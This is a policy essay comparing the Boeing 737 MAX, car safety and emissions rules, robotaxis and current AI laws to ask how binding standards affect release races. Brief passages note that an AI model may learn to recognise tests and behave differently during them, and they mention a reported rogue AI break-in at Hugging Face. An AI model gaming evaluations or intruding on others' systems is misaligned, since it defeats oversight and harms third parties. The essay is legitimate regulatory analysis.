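The new engines were larger, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. As a result, the aircraft's nose tended to rise in certain conditions, which can cause a stall. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down automatically. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during normal flight, and do it again after the pilots had corrected it. The FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review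 of the aircraft.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure, a category for which one sensor could be reliable enough. That classification depended on pilots reacting quickly, and FAA guidance assumed they would do so within four seconds. But in a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react and found the result "catastrophic". If airline pilots were likely to be that slow, the maximum acceptable failure rate should have been 10,000 times lower. Boeing recorded the test pilot's result in at least six internal documents but kept the single sensor.

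Boeing also had a commercial reason to draw as little attention to MCAS as possible. Airlines wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator, and Boeing made this a design objective. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

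In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". Managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an extra airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might lead to simulator training. Boeing also cut 2,000 hours of work on testing the aircraft's electronics, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

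In March 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request. Boeing didn't redo its failure analysis for the more powerful version.

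Delegation should have helped catch these problems, because the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about several of them. At least four knew about the ten-second test, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. After a test flight in 2016, one raised the same problem, but colleagues dismissed it. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of respondents in this role said they felt undue pressure.

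The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the 737 MAX approvals to Boeing, and that some FAA engineers had little experience of important parts of the aircraft. The FAA knew too little about the flight-control software MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The panel thought delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. An AI regulator would probably have to rely on developers' staff too, since they know most about the models, but it would need enough experts of its own to notice what those staff left out.

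### The crashes and their cost

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December, the FAA estimated that there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software, but it let airlines keep flying the MAX while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people.

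The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than China and the European Union, and kept it grounded for 20 months. By January 2020, Boeing had put the cost at nearly $19 billion, and later estimates exceed $20 billion.

Avoiding the Southwest rebate saved Boeing about 2% of the earlier figure. On that comparison alone, avoiding simulator training made financial sense only if it raised the chance of such a disaster by less than two percentage points. There is no sign that anyone at Boeing made this calculation. The chief engineer of the MAX programme said that when he approved the redesign, he didn't know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly. In the two-firm game, a firm runs its tests if accidents cost it enough, but that result depends on the decision-makers knowing about the risk.

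### Did the standard fail, or its enforcement?

Some of the failures were plainly in enforcement. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had also delivered about 200 aircraft on which it knew that a required alert, meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed, did not work. The FAA had not penalised Boeing for this by September 2020, when the committee published its findings.

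Better enforcement would not have been enough. Between the crashes, FAA staff reviewed how Boeing had certified MCAS, and their draft found no breach of the regulations. Boeing wasn't required to tell the FAA about the ten-second test. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing and the FAA followed the process for modified aircraft, but that process did not adequately cover how multiple changes could interact or how pilots would cope with them. The panel warned that as systems become more complex, a company can comply with every rule and still build something unsafe. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA.

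The approval rule therefore changed how competition affected Boeing but did not remove the pressure. Boeing could not skip certification, so it tried to limit how much there was to certify. It could also sell the aircraft before certification, and had more than 3,600 orders when the FAA issued the certificate in March 2017. Airlines would not have waited indefinitely for those jets, so the pressure to finish on time came from promises Boeing had made years earlier. AI companies that sign large contracts for unfinished models could put themselves in the same position.

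The MAX case is a poor guide to how often approval fails. Airbus competed in the same market under similar rules without a comparable disaster. But Boeing had a similar problem with its 787, which regulators grounded in 2013 after two battery incidents. American investigators later found that Boeing had made flawed safety assumptions and that the FAA's oversight had been inadequate.

### Two air taxis racing for a certificate

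The California companies Joby and Archer are each developing an electric air taxi that takes off vertically and carries a pilot and four passengers. Each wants to be certified before the other, which makes them close to a real example of the contest expected under the standards-as-advantage argument.

| | Joby | Archer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 2021 for commercial service | 2024 | 2024 |
| Progress towards a US type certificate | In the summer of 2026, still preparing for the flight tests that count towards it | In November 2026, still working towards a piloted switch from hovering to forward flight |
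| Target in 2026 for commercial service | End of 2026 | 2027 |

CAPA, an aviation news service, reports that Joby has begun the final phase of certification. Joby told reporters in the summer that it had "a finite amount of work" left before the flight tests, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year-End*. Archer's chief executive expects a pilot to complete the switch to forward flight by the end of the year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO sets year-end target for piloted transition flight* (2026) calls this switch the hardest technical step before the main certification work and warns that missing the deadline would also delay commercial service.

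Joby has been working with the FAA on certification for eight years, since 2018. The FAA caused some of the delay when it changed how it classified these aircraft in 2022. It published the final criteria for Joby's aircraft in March 2024 and for Archer's that May, even though Joby had started well before Archer. Pioneers of new medical devices have had a similar experience.

Waiting is expensive for air taxi developers. Archer lost $274.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.1 million, according to EconoTimes' *Archer Reports $274.6 Million Third-Quarter Loss on $5.1 Million Revenue* (2026). For the fourth quarter, it forecast a loss of $185 million to $205 million before interest, tax and certain other costs, or about $65 million a month. Two German competitors, Lilium and Volocopter, filed for insolvency in 2024. Archer is buying Boeing's Wisk, another air taxi developer,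 and needed only one more approval to complete the deal in November, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation Q3 2026* (2026) reported.

American law gives the first company to be certified no period of exclusivity, so the benefit of being first depends on what the company can secure before its rival arrives, such as landing sites, airline partners and passengers' trust. Joby and Archer have already secured some of these advantages without a certificate. Joby has a six-year exclusive right to run air taxis in Dubai, and Archer is the official air taxi provider for the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles. Being certified first is also worth less if other countries don't accept the certificate. EHang, a Chinese company, received the world's first type certificate for a passenger-carrying air taxi in 2023, but it does not allow EHang to sell rides in the United States.

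Despite the race, neither company has carried paying passengers in the United States without approval, and both have spent heavily to get it. This supports the claim that firms will compete to meet a binding standard if they think they can. It's too early to tell whether the competition will make the aircraft safer, or whether the company that finishes first will have found a better way to meet the standard or just a faster way to complete the paperwork.

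### Flying before certification

In 2025, the US government created the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, which lets companies and local governments begin limited operations with electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOLs) before the aircraft are fully certified. Archer flew its aircraft between Salinas and Monterey in California to show that it was ready for the programme, according to Aviation Week's *Archer Flies Piloted Midnight Between Salinas And Monterey*.

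Archer also received a federal certificate in November that lets it start piloted flights in Los Angeles within weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Archer Plans Piloted Midnight Flights in Los Angeles After FAA Approval* (2026). This market survey certificate allows Archer to demonstrate the aircraft to possible customers, but Archer still needs a type certificate before it can carry paying passengers.

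Early operations could weaken the incentive to finish certification. In the two-firm game, passing first was worth 40. If a firm could secure 10 of that beforehand by claiming the best routes and landing sites, passing first would be worth only 30, and the firm would spend less on trying to do so. The incentive weakens less if the early flights are only demonstrations, because the firm still can't earn much until it passes.

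Early flights could also speed up certification by showing the company and the FAA how the aircraft performs in everyday use. But a crash during the trial could set back both companies, including the more careful one. An AI regulator could run a similar trial by letting a developer offer an uncertified model to a small number of customers. The regulator would have to keep the trial small enough that the developer still wanted the certificate. It also could not rely on a small trial to contain a model that can harm people who aren't taking part.

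## What do cars show?

In the United States, carmakers don't need a regulator to approve the safety of a new model before they sell it. They declare that it meets the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some cars afterwards and can order a recall. European countries and Japan require approval first. Carmakers have also faced published crash-test scores, and pollution limits that no engine could meet when Congress set them.

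### The long fight over airbags

Carmakers had an early reason to think that safety doesn't attract buyers. In 1956 Ford promoted a package of seat belts, padding and a safer steering wheel. When its sales fell, executives blamed the campaign, according to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*.

In 1969 the US government proposed that every new car should have a passive restraint, a device that protects people in a crash without their having to put it on. The main candidates were the airbag and the much cheaper automatic seat belt, which wraps around the occupant as the door closes. *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (White, 1983), a Supreme Court opinion, counted about 60 official notices over the next 14 years, as regulators imposed, amended, rescinded and reimposed the requirement. The Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent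 of war against the airbag".

General Motors tried selling airbags during this period for an extra $181 to $300. It prepared to make 100,000 cars a year with them but built only 10,321 in three model years. GM blamed weak demand, but *Passive Restraint Systems*, published in 1982 by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that GM officials admitted they had failed to promote the technology. So the trial can't show whether well-informed buyers would have paid for airbags.

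NHTSA's 1977 version of the rule let carmakers choose their device, and the agency expected them to put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981, carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99% instead, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them off. NHTSA decided that the rule might save few lives and scrapped it. The Court told the agency to reconsider because it had not even considered requiring airbags. Carmakers had found a cheap way to comply that did little for safety, and an AI developer might do the same by training a model just to pass the safety test.

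*Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) describes how the next rule, in 1984, favoured airbags, the better device, over automatic belts. Carmakers had to fit passive restraints in 10% of their 1987 cars, rising to 40% in 1989 and all of them in 1990. During the phase-in, each car with an airbag counted as one and a half cars. A company that built a million cars in 1989 could therefore comply by fitting automatic belts in 400,000 of them or airbags in about 267,000.

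What followed looks a lot like the contest that the standards-as-advantage argument predicts. Mercedes had brought back the airbag as an option in 1984, and Chrysler made driver airbags standard in all its cars. Its chairman, Lee Iacocca, advertised them on television, although he had once lobbied the White House against the rule. Detroit's three big carmakers sold just over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. In the 1990 model year, a third of the cars that American companies sold at home had airbags, compared with 6% of Japanese companies' cars. By 1992 the Japanese were slightly ahead, so the Americans' lead had lasted about two years. By then Congress had passed a law requiring airbags in every new car from the 1998 model year.

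Researchers disagree about whether regulation or buyer demand drove the spread of airbags. Mannering and Winston (1995) found in *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* that carmakers offered airbags because people would pay for them, and that people became more willing to pay as they heard how airbags performed in real crashes. They concluded that the market had worked well and doubted the value of safety regulation. Abeles and colleagues think regulation forced much of the change, but they also show that the share of buyers who ranked safety as a car's most important attribute rose from less than 10% in the 1980s to about a third in the 1990s.

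These accounts are more compatible than they seem. By 1990, buyers of new cars had to choose between an airbag and an automatic belt, which many people hated. The rule had removed the cheapest option, a car with neither, and left companies to compete over the others, so we can't use what people paid for airbags in the 1990s to work out how the market would have developed without the rule.

Liability gave carmakers reasons both to install airbags and to leave them out. Crash victims sued them for leaving out airbags and often won settlements, until the Supreme Court ruled against such claims in 2000. But carmakers worried more about being sued over an airbag that went off by accident or hurt someone.

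That fear had some basis. Airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. This was partly because the official test required an airbag to protect a man-sized dummy without a seat belt in a 30 mph crash, so companies made airbags that inflated hard enough to kill a small person sitting too close.

NHTSA estimates that airbags had saved 12,776 people by August 2003, far more people than they killed. But *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggests that drivers used the extra safety to travel faster. Certification could have a similar effect in AI if people check a certified model's work less carefully.

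### Stars for crash tests

Euro NCAP, a crash-testing body backed by several European governments, published its first ratings in February 1997. A bad rating doesn't stop a company from selling a car, but it can put buyers off. The Rover 100 got one star, which drove away so many customers that Rover soon withdrew the car, according to What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*. The Rover was especially vulnerable, though, because its basic design was 17 years old.

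Carmakers complained that the tests were so severe that no car could get four stars, then the highest score. Five months later, Volvo's S40 got four stars (Global NCAP, *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*). It was the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997).

Volvo can't have designed a car in five months, and the S40 was already on sale when Euro NCAP published its first results. The rating rewarded safety work Volvo had already done, which buyers had no good way to see. In Akerlof's terms, the rating helped buyers tell good cars from lemons without banning any cars.

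Renault is better evidence that ratings change designs. Evo reports that the company made safety a priority for later models after its Laguna got only three stars. In June 2001, a new Laguna became the first car to get five stars, according to the European Commission. Renault's Modus also got five stars in 2004, though some people had thought this standard was too severe for very small cars.

Cars with more stars seem to be safer in real crashes. In 2002 the Swedish researchers Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall compared the ratings with police records of collisions between two cars. The risk of serious or fatal injury was about 30% lower in cars with three or four stars than in cars with two stars or no rating. This doesn't show that publishing the ratings made cars safer, because Europe also introduced compulsory crash tests for new models in 1998.

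Euro NCAP also rated how badly each car would injure a pedestrian. Carmakers took only five months to reach four stars for protecting people inside the car, but more than eight years to reach four stars for protecting pedestrians, with the Citroën C6 in 2005. Part of the delay may have been technical, but buyers also had less reason to care about the pedestrian score. The European Union began to require some pedestrian protection in new models in 2005, and in 2009 Euro NCAP made the pedestrian score part of a single overall rating.

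The pedestrian ratings suggest that a separate score for how well an AI model protects strangers would have little effect on sales. They also suggest that a rating body could make developers care about protecting strangers by including it in the score customers look at.

### A standard nobody could meet yet

The Clean Air Act of 1970, a pollution law rather than a safety law, is probably America's best-known "technology-forcing" law, meaning one that sets limits no existing technology can meet (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016). It required new cars to emit about 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) by the 1975 model year, and about 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, the president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, supported the law, arguing that individual buyers would not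 pay extra for a cleaner car.

The largest American carmakers said they could not meet the 1975 limits in time. In late 1972 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that a car from Honda, then known mainly for motorcycles, met them without a catalytic converter, the device that cleans exhaust gases after they leave the engine. The car's CVCC engine had a small extra chamber beside each cylinder, where the spark plug lit a fuel-rich mixture. The flame then spread into a much leaner mixture in the cylinder, which burned slowly and left little pollution.

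Honda gained a lot. It licensed the design to Toyota, Ford, Chrysler and Isuzu, and its American car sales rose from about 40,000 in 1974 to about 100,000 in 1975, the year the engine arrived there. But the oil crisis had just made fuel expensive, and buyers may have cared more about the small cars' low fuel use than about their exhaust.

Honda's rivals also never had to leave the market, because the government kept moving the deadlines.

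| Decision | Model year for hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits | Model year for nitrogen oxide limit |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, 1970 | 1975 | 1976 |
| EPA, 1973 | 1976 | 1977 |
| Congress, 1974 | 1977 | 1978 |
| EPA, 1975 | 1978 | No change |
| Congress, 1977 | 1980 for hydrocarbons, 1981 for carbon monoxide | 1981, with a weaker limit |

The law let the EPA suspend the limits for a year if carmakers couldn't meet them. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* describes the series of hearings the agency held to decide whether to do so. The EPA had trouble finding out what was feasible, partly because a 1969 antitrust settlement barred the carmakers from sharing their research on emissions. Honda's engine was useful evidence that a car could meet the limits. But enforcing them on time could have shut down much of the American car industry, and no government was likely to do that.

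A company gains much less from meeting a standard first if everyone expects the regulator to postpone the deadline whenever the biggest firms are late. An AI regulator would also be tempted to postpone a deadline if one small developer met the standard and the leading companies did not.

The law still worked, but later than Congress had planned. Weaker interim limits led most carmakers to fit catalytic converters from 1975. According to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970. This supports the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, that strict rules lead to innovation. But Honda's engine was not the lasting solution, and the company switched to catalytic converters in the 1980s.

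Emissions rules also led to a case of cheating on tests. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an official test and reduce emissions during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote this software deliberately, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without its developer intending it.

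### Certified first, and hardly sold

Engineers sort automated driving into levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the driver can look away under certain conditions but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its permitted area.

UN Regulation 157, the first binding international rule for Level 3 automated driving, came into force in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h.

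Honda was even earlier. Japan's transport ministry approved its Level 3 system in November 2020, after Honda had simulated about 10 million situations and driven 1.3 million kilometres on expressways. Honda (2021) announced a production run of 100 cars. They were priced at 11 million yen (about $100,000) and available only by lease. Honda evidently treated this as a trial, so we can't infer much about demand from the small number.

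Mercedes-Benz tried harder to sell its system. In December 2021 it received the first approval under the UN regulation (Hübner, 2021, *World's first approval for automatic lane-keeping system*). In June 2023 it became the first company that California allowed to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public, according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV, 2023).

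By April 2024, Mercedes had 65 cars with its autonomous Drive Pilot system on offer in California and had sold one, according to Fortune's *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S* (2024). The system cost $2,500 a year and worked only in heavy daytime traffic on certain freeways, at speeds below 40 mph.

Mercedes has left Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, out of the 2026 S-Class and replaced it with an advanced Level 2 system that can handle city traffic but needs a driver to watch the road. The company told WardsAuto that it had reconsidered American regulation, which differs from state to state, and Drive Pilot's value to customers. Slashdot's *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature* relays a report that demand was middling and the technology expensive to produce. Mercedes still plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph.

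In this case, a company was the first to get certified but gained almost nothing, partly because the regulation's original speed limit confined the system to traffic jams. The UN has since raised the limit to 130 km/h, as Driving Vision News reported.

Mercedes also had to compete with products that didn't need the certificate. Because the driver remained responsible for the car, Tesla could sell a Level 2 system that worked on far more roads. A standard gives the first company to meet it an advantage only if customers can't buy a good substitute that is exempt. An AI rule that applied to fully autonomous agents, but not to assistants that ask a person to click "approve", might have the same problem.

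### Robotaxis under lighter rules

No federal rule required American companies developing driverless taxis to get approval for automated driving, and state rules varied widely. In 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company would not apply for a permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which welcomed them.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The person who was supposed to watch the road was looking at a phone, and Uber had stopped putting a second person in its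 test cars a few months earlier.

The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020.

Cruise, which General Motors owned, had California's permission to carry passengers without a driver. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

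General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. By then, Cruise had lost its head start in San Francisco because of the suspension, while Waymo, its main rival there, had kept operating.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crash record with the estimated number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives approximate numbers calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published.

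| Type of crash | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |

Waymo chose the method, but outsiders can check much of the data because since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. This disclosure rule produces comparable results for every company, which AI developers' safety reports don't yet do. Quartz (2026) says that the research has passed peer review, but that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

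The data are also weaker for deaths than for injuries. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. That rate implies only about three deaths even over 271 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison.

Waymo has carried passengers for hundreds of millions of miles, while Mercedes sold very few Level 3 cars. This is weak evidence that light rules worked better than certification, because about 55% of Waymo's miles were in California, where it needed permits. A driverless taxi is also a more valuable product than a car that drives itself in traffic jams.

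Reputation and the threat of losing a permit probably gave Waymo reasons to be careful. Cruise faced the same pressures, but they did not prevent its crash or its false report. They did take Cruise off the road before its cars could hurt more people, which was possible because each car could injure only a few people at a time. An AI model that thousands of people can misuse at once might do far more damage before a regulator suspended it.

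A UN forum adopted an international standard for fully driverless cars only after all this, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The standard requires a safety case, like those that some AI developers write. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must support their claims with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads, and that their cars must drive at least as well as a competent human.

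This fits Dean Ball's view that good standards grow out of practice, although the practice included the accidents in Tempe and San Francisco. Regulators could also use human drivers as a benchmark because police have recorded crashes for decades. For AI models, regulators have no comparable record to use in deciding how often a model may be allowed to help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon.

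## What have AI rules done to release dates so far?

Most AI developers, unlike drug companies and aircraft makers, don't need a regulator's permission before they sell a new product. The table covers the main AI rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | In force | Before release, a developer must | Largest penalty | Can it hold back a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for public chatbots | Since August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register the model | Suspension of the service | Yes |
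| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Show that the system meets the Act's requirements, usually by assessing itself | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | Yes, once in force |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test the model and reduce its risks | The same | Not in advance, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
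| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model, and register with the state | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Only if the developer has not registered |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | $1 million per violation | No |

In the two-firm game, firms had a reason to race through their tests only because the law kept untested models off the market. China's rule also keeps untested public chatbots off the market, although its assessment is mainly about whether their answers are legal and politically acceptable. The American laws instead require companies to disclose information.

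### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework that explains how they look for catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. For each new model above the computing threshold, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments "before, or concurrently with" its release.

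A company can therefore publish the summary and release the model on the same day. The law could still delay a company that tends to publish late. If the law had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to write its safety report faster or delay the release by up to three weeks.

The state can also fine a developer for breaking its own framework. If a company promises in its framework not to release a model until certain safeguards are ready, the state can enforce that promise. But the risk of a fine gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. The company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

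The fines are small. The smallest company covered has revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. In the two-firm game, a regulator that could only fine offenders had to take about two-thirds of what the first firm earned.

Many leading models may also fall below the threshold. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that this count includes the later stages of training, and calls the disclosure bad news for any agreement that relies on monitoring computing power. A reply to the post suggests that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed the threshold. California's Department of Technology must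 recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to change the definition.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face either. The incidents that developers must report mostly involve death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that only compromises another company's computers may not qualify. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

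New York's RAISE Act still contained a ban of that kind when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). Within three weeks, state senators had a replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which follows SB 53 closely and omits the ban. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York therefore dropped the ban, the provision most likely to delay a release, before it could take effect.

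The final RAISE Act is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must also register and help fund the office that supervises them. A large developer that hasn't registered may not release a frontier model in New York, but the penalty is $1,000 a day plus whatever it owes. Registration mainly requires the names of the company, its owners and its contacts, so completing it shouldn't delay a release.

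Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York opened registration on 10 November and that a similar law in Illinois, SB 315, starts in 2027. A week after registration opened, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

Supporters of these laws did not mainly want to delay releases. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safeguards, lets the state check their claims, and generates evidence for later policy. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules. That is a reasonable case for disclosure, but it also means that the state laws provide little evidence of how a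 binding standard would affect a race.

### The 30-day federal review

Congress has passed no general law on private AI systems. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine powerful models before their release. An earlier draft proposed a 90-day review. According to PPC Land, Trump delayed signing it after the industry and David Sacks, a former White House adviser, objected, and the final order allows 30 days.

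An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't by itself forbid a company to sell a model, so the review depends heavily on companies' cooperation. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 that month because the government asked it to. Anthropic was already limiting its Mythos model to selected partners, such as banks and big technology companies. An outsider would have trouble distinguishing a delay caused by the order from one the company wanted anyway.

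### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to every company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it (including by red-teaming), reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act sets no pass mark for these tests, and the developer doesn't need approval to release the model.

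In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model. They can instead send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 working days later.

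The code also suggests giving testers at least 20 working days for most of the serious risks, which is the closest any of the Western rules comes to a minimum testing period. This would not have slowed Company B in Bores's example, which tested for three months, but OpenAI's one week of testing for GPT-4o was much shorter than the code suggests.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their annual worldwide revenue, or about 11 days' sales. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Such an order could cost a developer more than the fine, because it would lose the customers it gained by releasing early. The threat might therefore make companies test more carefully, even though nobody checks the results before release. These powers are only a few months old, so it's too early to tell whether it has.

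The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, look more like an approval rule. A company must show that its system meets requirements on accuracy, data and human oversight before selling it. Most companies can assess this themselves, but some products need a certificate from an outside body.

The requirements are broad, and companies were supposed to rely on detailed technical standards to work out how to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to finish these by April 2025, but they missed the date. The EU postponed the duties by 16 months for uses such as hiring and credit, as the August 2026 deadline was approaching and the standards were still incomplete. It gave AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, an extra year, until August 2028.

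The unfinished standards therefore delayed the rule rather than the products. A company that had spent heavily to be ready by August 2026 lost most of its head start, much as Honda did when the US government kept moving the deadlines for clean engines. If the EU had kept to its date without the standards, cautious companies that couldn't tell whether they complied might have held products back.

### Products that reached Europe late

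Several AI products have reached the EU months after other markets. The table gives some well-known cases, so it shows how long a delay can be rather than how long delays usually are.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Delay | Main law involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Privacy |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Privacy |
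| Llama 3.2 models that can read images | September 2024 | Meta's licence excluded EU users | None set | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Competition |

None of these delays is good evidence about AI safety rules. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's privacy regulator said the company had not given it enough information. The same regulator asked Meta to wait before training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta still planned to release its image-reading models in Britain, whose privacy law was almost identical, so the text of the law can't fully explain what happened. Meta complained that European regulators were unpredictable and slow to say what the law allowed.

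Apple blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires it to let rivals' products work with its devices. Apple was campaigning against the law, so it had a motive to exaggerate the problem. But it did offer Apple Intelligence on Macs in the EU from October 2024, and the law's special duties covered iPhones but not Macs, which suggests that the law did affect the decision. Language support may also explain part of the five-month delay, since the update that brought the features to European iPhones also added French, German, Italian and Spanish.

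Regulators have also acted after a release. Italy's privacy authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country at the end of March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. It returned quickly partly because OpenAI could fix the problem without changing the model. A company whose model helped users build weapons might need much longer to fix it.

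There is less evidence on the AI Act itself. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on the same day, 7 August 2025, five days after the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The Commission could not yet enforce those duties with fines, so this was a weak test of the Act's effect. Still, the release counts against the prediction that the Act would keep the leading models out of Europe from the start.

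### What testing costs

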